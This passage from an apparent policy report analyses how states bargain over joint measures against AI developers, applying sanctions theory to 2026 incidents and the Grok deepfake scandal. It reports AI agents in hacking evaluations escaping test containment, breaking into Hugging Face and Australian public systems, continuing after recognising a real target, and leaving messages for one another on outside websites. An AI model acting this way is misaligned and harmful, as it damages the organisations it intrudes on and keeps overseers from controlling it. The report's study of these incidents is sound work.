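Even when every state would gain from an agreement, they may disagree about its terms. In the first version of the example, D would accept 15 and the others could pay up to 75, so they can bargain over the difference of 60. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in nearly all international cooperation, states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt and then have to enforce the one they choose, although each may be tempted to cheat. Earlier theorists had mostly treated bargaining and enforcement as features of different kinds of problem.

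Those theorists also thought that cooperation was easier when states expected to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheated today could suffer for it later. Fearon agrees that this expectation helps enforce an agreement but finds that it also makes the agreement harder to reach. If an agreement will last for decades, a slightly better share is worth a great deal, so each state has more reason to hold out for it.

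In Fearon's model, two states have to choose between two agreements, and each prefers a different one. Both wait for the other to give in. If neither gives in immediately, the average delay is:

*delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])*

Here *x − y* is how much more each state gets per year from its preferred agreement than from the other one. Without an agreement, the states lose *c₁* and *c₂* a year, and *r* is the rate at which they discount future benefits. In one of Fearon's examples, *x − y* is 1, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and the discount rate is 10%, so the average delay is one year. If the states cared more about the future and discounted it at only 5%, the average delay would be two years. If the rate stayed at 10% but each state lost only 1 a year without an agreement, it would be five years.

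These are the longest average delays the model allows, but the states agree sooner in some of its other solutions. Fearon assumes that they cannot split the difference, which real negotiators often can. The evidence consists of historical comparisons, because there is no good way to measure how much governments discount the future. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, they let several deadlines pass while the United States and Europe argued over farm subsidies.

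If Fearon is right, states will agree more quickly on a response to a single AI incident than on permanent rules for punishing developers. They will also move faster while the harm continues, because delay then hurts them more. But members have little reason to keep their promises if they don't expect the coalition to last. A fixed term with a date for renegotiation might help, because a state that accepted poor terms could hope to improve them.

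States may also be unsure of one another's costs. D has a reason to claim that joining would cost it 55 instead of 40, and to delay to make the claim convincing. A shared method for measuring exposure would make this bluffing harder.

Threatening to exclude a state can shorten the bargaining. Fearon cites the negotiations over the EU's Single European Act, when France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area without Britain whenever talks with Britain stalled. In the first version of the example, A, B and C could tell D that they would go ahead without it. They could not make that threat when success required 60% of revenue, so D could hold out for a large payment even though it would gain 60 by joining without one.

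Fearon also warns against judging cooperation only by the negotiations that take place. Governments that expect widespread cheating may never negotiate seriously, or may sign something vague. A weak joint statement about an AI developer could therefore mean that governments doubted they could enforce a stronger one, even if they agreed about the harm. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) applies Fearon's distinction to sanctions and traces their failures mainly to enforcement.

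### Why the leading state has to bear a cost

One state usually organises sanctions and asks others to follow. According to Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, that state's willingness to accept heavy costs and the involvement of international institutions are two of the main things that make the sanctions credible. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, explains that the leading state promises benefits to those that join or threatens those that do not, but the others may suspect that it will abandon the sanctions. If it has already adopted measures that hurt its own economy, abandoning them would embarrass it at home and abroad, so its promises and threats become easier to believe.

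The United States failed to set an example of burden-sharing when it tried to stop the Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe in the early 1980s. President Carter had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and American farmers complained that the embargo hurt them more than it hurt the Soviets. Ronald Reagan lifted it three months after taking office, according to *Ban on Soviet trade*. His administration then pressed Europeans to give up their energy trade with Moscow and blacklisted dozens of European companies. According to an article in Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, the allies thought this hypocritical, and the American refusal to share the burden helped defeat the sanctions.

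Martin also found that costly measures tended to go with high levels of cooperation in 99 cases of sanctions since 1945. But the estimates of how many countries would join are imprecise. In every example Martin calculated, the plausible range included a single country acting alone. Governments may also choose costly measures when an issue is serious, and a serious issue could attract partners even without those measures. The data may omit cases in which no state took the lead, because these never became sanctions.

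In the case of an AI developer, this suggests that D would be a more convincing leader than A, whose cost is only 2. If D stopped its own ministries from buying the developer's models before asking other states to act, those states would have good reason to think it was serious. This matters most when every state is necessary, because the others have most reason to doubt D's participation. But D also has the least reason to go first. The home state would bear a visible cost too, as the United States did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

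A state's past behaviour may also persuade partners. A statistical study published in 2023 used 1,325 sanctions threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005 to compare two explanations for cooperation. One is that states expect to need each other again. The other is that states cooperate with a leader because they have seen it keep its commitments to others. Suppose that a state loses 15 overall by joining, but its partner gains 25. In theory, the two can keep helping each other if the chance of another such occasion is above 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Reputation can also replace repeated dealings if states have the same 60% chance of knowing how a partner behaved in the past.

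The study measured a leader's reputation by its commitment to up to five earlier sanctions, and repeated dealings by how many international organisations it belonged to and for how long. Only 285 of the 1,325 cases were multilateral. Leaders with a moderate or strong record of commitment were more likely to have partners, and long membership made little difference for them. For leaders with a weak record, belonging to more organisations for longer raised the chance of a coalition.

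These are correlations, and membership of organisations is a rough measure of how often governments depend on one another. No state has led enough joint measures against AI developers to have a reputation for it, so partners would have to judge a leader by its conduct in other fields or rely on organisations they already belong to. Either might help a government with a good record on sanctions or data protection, but that government may not show the same commitment when dealing with a developer it depends on.

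### Penalties for staying out

A coalition can also encourage states to join by making it worse to stay out. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes this for climate policy, where countries have a reason to free ride because each benefits from others' emission cuts. Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so it is $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, so joining leaves it $44.1 billion better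 off.

Without a tariff, no region joined in any version. With a tariff, large and stable clubs formed as long as the carbon price was moderate. When the target was $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. The milder demand achieved more because it attracted more members, as in the four-state example.

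Nordhaus excludes side payments from the model, arguing that they make coalitions unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and any two can change the division. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then make one of them a better offer. Any division can be overturned in this way. A payment to D could start a similar dispute if C then demanded one too. A penalty of 15 on D would have the same effect on its decision as a payment of 15, and the members would keep their money.

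Applying this to an AI developer raises several problems. Nordhaus's tariffs, at least when small, benefit the countries that impose them, whereas many penalties against D would also hurt the coalition. Excluding D from a joint purchasing scheme, for example, would weaken the remaining buyers. Withholding shared test results would do the members little harm but might leave people in D less safe. Nordhaus also assumes that trade law forbids retaliation against the club. Without that protection, the home state could punish D for joining, and D's partners could punish it for staying out. If D expected retaliation of 70, its partners would need a penalty of 85 to bring it in, which is severe treatment for a friendly government that has harmed nobody.

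### Lobbies and disagreement about the harm

The participation condition treats each state as a single decision-maker that adds up its gains and losses. But a few companies may bear most of the losses and lobby hard, while the benefits of a safer product are spread across the public. Martin notes that American firms lobbied Congress to weaken the pipeline sanctions in 1982, and that members introduced bills to end them. Suppose such pressure led each government in the first version of the example to count commercial losses at twice their real size. The losses would become 4, 12, 30 and 80, only A would join, and the chance of success would fall from 40% to 10%. Lobbying can also favor joining, since a local AI company might gain customers if its government restricted a foreign rival.

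Some leaders benefit from being seen to act, whether or not the measures work. If D's government valued looking firm at 15, it would join without payment, but it would have less reason to enforce the measures after the announcement. Wei excludes purely symbolic sanctions from the theory because a government that does not care about the result has no need to compare chances of success.

Governments may also value success differently, although the example gives them all the same figure. D would join without payment if it valued success at 160. A state whose investment fund owns shares in the developer might value success at much less than 100. It might even prefer the measures to fail if success meant a large payment to victims.

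Uncertainty about the harm has a similar effect. Suppose C agrees that the harm would be worth 100 to prevent but thinks there is only a 70% chance that the developer's model is causing it. C's expected gain from joining falls from 20 to 14, below its cost of 15, so it leaves. Evidence that raised its estimate to 75% would bring it back without any payment.

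## Establishing the facts after an incident

A small difference in how sure a government is about the harm can decide whether it joins a response, as with C in the four-state example. Governments that see different evidence can therefore make different decisions even if they face the same costs. They can also agree that something went wrong but disagree about what to demand. If a badly set-up test caused the incident, the developer needs a better test environment. If the model took actions it had identified as outside its task, the developer may have to change how it trains models, which is slower and more expensive.

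Governments faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

### The incidents

The best-known incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models got onto the internet and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

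OpenAI said its own security team had discovered its agent's activity. But Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company realised what the agent had done only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, contacted the FBI and gone public. OpenAI replied that Reuters' account contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. Both versions fit the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents on 19 July and they linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

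The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It soon found three incidents, the oldest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. The details only partly support that description, because one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, although the newest model stopped once it recognised this.

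OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face intrusion also uncovered activity in June involving four Australian public bodies. In the most serious case, a model searching for figures on medicine spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The agents appear to have downloaded only public material from another of the bodies. Australia's government learned of this on 10 September from an email to a public inbox, according to AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*.

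| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | 20 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had found it | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them at first | 30 July |
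| OpenAI and Australian public bodies | June | Mid-August | 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister |

These first accounts were incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on at least ten outside websites, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). The same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. A coalition that had agreed on an account of the facts in early August would have had to revise it within six weeks.

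### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. It includes the developer's instructions to the agents, records of the agents' actions and the models themselves. An affected organisation sees only what happened inside its own systems, and sometimes it misses even that. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed Claude's activity. Even other AI companies had to wait for OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on.

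The home state is next best placed to establish the facts, because its courts and investigators can usually compel a local company to hand over records. A host state can examine computers on its own territory. Australia's government opened a forensic investigation of the Medicare portal with help from its cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). This kind of investigation can establish which files an agent opened, but probably not why it opened them or which other countries' systems it entered.

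But agents sometimes leave traces in public. The researchers who found the ten websites worked independently of OpenAI, and governments could commission similar searches to check what a developer tells them.

### Notice

Fact-finding starts when someone tells a government about the incident. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents, as the French technology site KultureGeek explains. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reporting. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed them privately before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission was to gain its enforcement powers two days later, which may have encouraged the companies to brief officials.

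Much of the delay came before the developers had noticed anything. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach about two months after it happened, and Anthropic's search came about three months after its April incident. OpenAI then took nearly four weeks to tell Australia. It later apologised for this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents.

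Some proposals would give developers 24 to 48 hours to notify governments. If a 48-hour deadline had also applied to notifying affected organisations, and had started when the developer identified the incident, OpenAI would have met it for Hugging Face but missed it by more than three weeks for Australia. Anthropic, which found its incidents on a Friday and sent its notices on the Monday, would have missed it by about a day. No such deadline would have shortened the months before the incidents were discovered.

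It may also be hard to decide when a developer has discovered an incident. An OpenAI team saw in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what this meant. Governments would receive many false alarms if the reporting deadline ran from the first odd sign, but a slow investigation would delay the report if the deadline ran from the moment the developer understood everything. A short deadline would work better if the developer could send a brief first notice and correct it later.

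Governments have a few channels for warning one another. Britain and Australia made an agreement in May 2026, and the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and few people outside OpenAI probably knew about the Australian websites in late August. An agreement between two governments also does not by itself require a company to tell either of them anything.

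### Preserving the records

Courts in the home state can usually order a company to keep its records. A host state's regulator can make the same demand but may struggle to enforce it when the records are on servers abroad. Even a prompt order may come too late, because a developer can accidentally destroy evidence while fixing the problem.

OpenAI lost evidence about its agents' behaviour before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem. In early July, the agents caused an internal software service to fail. The security team rebuilt the service, which erased messages the agents had been leaving for one another. The leaders of the response did not know about the messages. OpenAI could still reconstruct part of what had happened. Its August account, for example, dates the first message to 12 May. But the original messages would have made the investigation easier.

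Records that a developer keeps routinely are likely to be more useful than those it keeps on request. Anthropic could look back to April because it had stored its test transcripts. A government could require a minimum storage period in its purchasing contracts before any incident occurs, without a new law. The model involved in an incident is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and restricted its researchers' access to it, so investigators may still be able to examine it.

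Affected organisations can also lose evidence when they are notified late. Many organisations delete old access logs to save space, so an Australian agency that first heard in September about activity in June may have lost some of its logs.

### Questions to the developer

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic declined when members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency wanted to discuss the risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to require answers and, where necessary, access to models. But its capacity is limited. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in the year, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

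The AI Office first reviewed the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission says that the EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the AI Act, held a special meeting on 9 October on loss of control over models. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office then acted on the panel's advice and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, announced the requests in Dublin that month.

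The Commission sent each company two requests, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected European organisations and how the company had since changed its risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, more than four months after OpenAI's first disclosure.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, which was still the official position two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. They might also provoke the US government, which has long objected to the EU's treatment of American technology firms.

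Other governments questioned the companies mostly through politicians. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a parliamentary committee scheduled a hearing with another OpenAI executive for 6 October. The US Senate held a hearing around the same time. Politicians can question a company within days and in public, but they often lack the technical staff to check its answers.

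### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

The Commission may lack the legal power to punish what it finds, because the AI Act exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since the models were being tested.

There are two arguments for applying the EU AI Act. According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official thinks happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the companies may have broken the rules earlier, by failing to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 gives this second argument some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce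 risks from developing their models as well as from selling them.

The official's reading would apply the law only after a developer had lost control of a model, so the Commission could penalise an escape but could not require precautions beforehand. The other reading would let the Commission examine how a company plans and supervises its tests, but a court might reject that reading because it narrows the research exemption more.

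The exemption probably protects some of the models better than others. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was not just a research prototype, and the incidents at Anthropic involved two named Claude models as well as an internal one. A company that already sells a model in Europe will find it harder to argue that the model is only for research, though a court might still exempt a particular test of it.

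If the companies won this argument in court, the Commission might be unable to fine them, but its factual findings could still help other states. Australia, for example, would apply its own law to what happened on its own computers, and the EU exemption would not bind it.

### Independent testing

A developer's answers are more convincing if someone else can check them against the model. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report, METR and Redwood published their own report on the models' behaviour. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a similar review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. These reviewers are independent experts, but they worked by agreement with the developer, which could refuse them access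 or end the arrangement.

Governments can test models themselves if they have access. The AI Office can now demand access, while Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience but relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The institute's work has given Britain some evidence of its own about how OpenAI and Anthropic models behave. In August it announced that the companies' models had taken unapproved actions in evaluations, including attacks on websites, according to *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

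In September the White House interfered with this access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and had applied the same policy to every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

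The effect was uneven. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with the institute, and had released it only to a group of American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the company's second unsubmitted model in a month. But the institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The Trump administration dropped the request within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. The announcement named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and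 reports of the US request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Britain ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

To check developers' accounts of incidents like those of 2026, governments would need access to the models involved, including those never released, with the same safeguards switched off. The agents ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. A tester who examined only the public version might therefore find nothing wrong. Developers will be reluctant to hand over models with safeguards switched off, with some reason, because a leak could give anyone a powerful hacking tool. Testers could instead work on the developer's premises, but the developer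 would then control the conditions.

### Four governments and no joint finding

By early December 2026, the EU, Australia, Britain and the United States had not announced a joint investigation or a shared account of any of these incidents. Their separate responses varied widely. The Commission had gone furthest in using legal powers against the companies. Australia had examined its own systems and publicly confronted OpenAI. Britain's data protection regulator said in August that it was monitoring developments and had not announced an investigation, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. In the United States, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt models, and a separate bill to require independent security audits.

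The governments knew about one another's problems. When Virkkunen addressed the scientific panel in October, she spoke of incidents at several developers, and the affected websites included Australian ones. But the Commission asked the companies about harm to European organisations, Australia investigated Australian websites, and nobody was responsible for investigating the incidents as a whole.

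Legal differences help explain this. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to break into a real company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring such a charge under current law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI, replies that a company can plead ignorance only the first time. Some experts think the Federal Trade Commission could instead treat the intrusions as an unfair or deceptive business practice. The European case depends much less on intent than on whether the companies assessed their risks properly.

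States would find it easier to agree on facts than on guilt. A joint finding could record which systems the agents entered, when the developer's staff first had signs of it and what they did next, and leave each state to decide whether this broke its own law. It could also mark which facts are based only on the developer's account. A developer can use small errors to discredit the rest of the finding. For instance, Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the Medicare portal as containing private information, whereas Australian officials said it held only aggregate statistics.

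No existing body has the power to make such a finding for all four governments. Under the scientific panel's rules on EUR-Lex, national authorities in the EU can ask the panel for support through the AI Office, but Britain and Australia are outside that arrangement. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes Anthropic's. Its summary of the case is AI-generated, and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) warns readers not to treat it as the official view of the organisation or its members.

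The United States could contribute the most evidence but has shown little interest in a common procedure. In September Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI, and President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The other three could still do much without Washington. Australia has forensic evidence from a system that an agent entered, the Commission has written answers from both developers, and Britain has testers who know the models well. Before comparing what they have, they would need to agree on how to handle confidential material, since the Commission's questions and the companies' replies are not public.

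## Whether a triggering incident brings states together

A triggering incident is a visible harm or failure after which governments consider measures they had not been ready to take. It may make each government more willing to act without leading them to act together. The agent incidents of summer 2026 were public and both developers admitted them, yet four governments handled them separately. Some researchers expect a worse event to have a bigger effect.

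### How an incident changes a government's calculation

Political scientists call this kind of shock a focusing event. Thomas Birkland argued in a 1998 article, *Focusing events, mobilization, and agenda setting*, that such events change which issues dominate debate in a field. Interest groups then try to widen or contain the issue, and their success depends on the type of event and how well organised they already are. The theory explains why governments start discussing an issue but does not predict what they will decide.

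Wilkinson and colleagues apply the idea to AI in their Chatham House paper. They think international rules for AI are close to impossible in normal times, and that rapid progress may come only when inaction becomes too harmful to governments and companies. A crisis makes inaction politically damaging and weakens those who can usually block a decision, but only briefly, because attention moves on and they regain their influence.

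The four-state example can include all three effects. State D stays out because joining brings it 25 and costs it 40. Suppose an incident doubles the value D places on success, from 100 to 200. Joining then brings D 50, so it is willing to join. But if the increase halves every eight weeks, D's gain falls below its cost after about six weeks. A coalition that needs ten weeks to negotiate a text will lose D, even though D was willing at the start. The eight-week figure is invented, and the real one would depend on the harm and on what else was in the news.

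### Three earlier crises

Wilkinson and colleagues think four factors decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules. Governments have to frame it as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Someone needs enough recognised authority to decide quickly. Channels for turning decisions into action, such as laws and international bodies, should already exist. And enough of the important players must have an incentive to keep the reforms going after the crisis.

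The financial crisis of 2008 met all four conditions. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic coordination, and the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body. New capital rules for banks followed. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

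In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers to extort payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack produced few international rules, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with helping to clarify which cyberattacks by states are unacceptable, but that effect was probably modest, since UN experts had already drawn up the relevant norms by 2015.

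COVID-19 was the largest of the three crises but produced the weakest joint response. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But governments disputed the origin of the virus, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. States mostly made their own rules and competed for vaccines. The later Pandemic Agreement omitted some important commitments and made others non-binding.

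These cases suggest that the size of a crisis matters less than whether states share the harm and already have somewhere to coordinate. But in none of the three did governments have to agree on measures against a single company that some of them profited from, so the cases are a weak guide to how states with unequal commercial ties to an AI developer would respond. In 2008 the major economies had similar incentives because they were all losing money. After an AI incident, the developer's home state and investors may lose more from the response than from the harm.

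### The Grok image scandal

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and built into his social network X. Users were asking it to undress women in photographs by May 2025, but the practice drew far less attention then. The surge in these images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The article reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million images of women and children, according to The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders’ systems under DSA* (2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images showed child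 sexual abuse.

Governments reacted within days.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Action | Latest known outcome, to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Japan | Summoned X's local subsidiary and made a non-binding request for improvements | X had not replied a week later |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 1 February |
| 10 January | Canada | AI minister ruled out a ban on X | Privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
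| By 10 January | United States | Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X | Britain did not ban X |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| 12 January | Britain | Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation into X | No provisional decision by mid-October |
| 14 January | California | Attorney general announced an investigation into xAI | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
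| 16 January | Philippines | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation into X | No decision by 3 December |
| 3 February | France | Searched X's Paris offices, with help from Europol | Musk ignored a summons for 20 April; prosecutors continued the case |
| 23 February | 61 data protection authorities | Issued a joint statement | Reminded companies of existing law |

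India also demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok producing sexualised content, according to Just Security. The French search was only partly a reaction to the scandal, because prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms and extended that case to the images.

By 9 January the company had limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs on X to show real people in revealing clothing. Just Security describes this as country-by-country compliance, since the company blocked such images only where they were illegal. It is hard to tell which government's actions led to the changes, because by 14 January two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. California, the company's home jurisdiction, also announced its own investigation that day.

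The changes also did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it those people had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Grok was still generating sexual deepfakes in June.

The joint statement of 23 February came closest to a worldwide joint response. The Global Privacy Assembly, an existing association of privacy regulators, coordinated it, as EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* explains. (The EDPB brings together the EU's privacy regulators.) Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authorities adopted joint statement on AI generated imagery* (2026) lists authorities from Australia, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland among the signatories. *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026) treats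 the statement as a warning that regulators intend to act. Its headline overstates the number of countries, because the 61 includes Hong Kong's regulator and the EDPB itself. The statement gave the regulators a common position, but a joint response also needs agreed measures.

The outrage over Grok did prompt the EU to agree on a ban. Since 2 December, its AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Twenty-seven states with different ties to American developers adopted the same rule within months because they shared a legislature that was already revising the Act, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues' argument about existing channels.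 The ban applies to a type of product, though, and does not punish X for what Grok had already done.

### Speed, severity and exposure

The three Southeast Asian governments acted quickly and severely, but briefly. Indonesia blocked Grok ten days after the flood began and kept the block in place for 22 days. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and the Philippines' five. Britain and the EU have threatened heavier penalties but have not yet imposed any over Grok.

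Legal powers explain much of the difference. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could cut off the service first and negotiate afterwards. In Britain, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before it can impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Only a court can order internet providers to block a site (Mann 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Japan's AI law contains no penalties, and X's silence suggests that not every foreign company treats ministry guidance as binding.

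Gaps in the law also mattered less than they might have. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app because of how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The company still restricted the app after Ofcom approached it. By October it had also stopped users with British internet addresses from viewing or making pornographic content in the app, though these later restrictions protected only people in Britain. A regulator can evidently win changes beyond its formal powers, at least when it is investigating the same group over something else.

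Commercial exposure is harder to assess. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Those users give the EU leverage over the company, but their number is weak evidence of what Europe would lose without it. Indonesia blocked only a chatbot, for which users could find substitutes, whereas the ban that Britain was considering and Canada ruled out would have covered a whole social network. Having little to lose could explain why some states blocked quickly as well as their legal powers do.

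American threats did not stop governments from opening cases. Ofcom began its investigation two days after Musk and Luna attacked Britain's talk of a ban. The Commission opened its Grok case seven weeks after it angered the Trump administration by fining X €120 million for other breaches in December 2025. Threats might still delay the decisions. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense American pressure to scale back enforcement. But the Commission took two years to reach its December 2025 fine, so ten months without a decision on Grok is not unusual.

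A slow case can outlast the order that preserves its evidence. In January the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The case is still open in December, so the Commission has only weeks to extend the order if it has not already done so.

Canada's example suggests that commercial exposure affects ministers more than independent regulators. Its AI minister ruled out a ban on X within days, while its privacy commissioner investigated and found a breach five months later. But a finding is also much less risky for a government than a ban, so this could just be another case of governments choosing the less risky measure.

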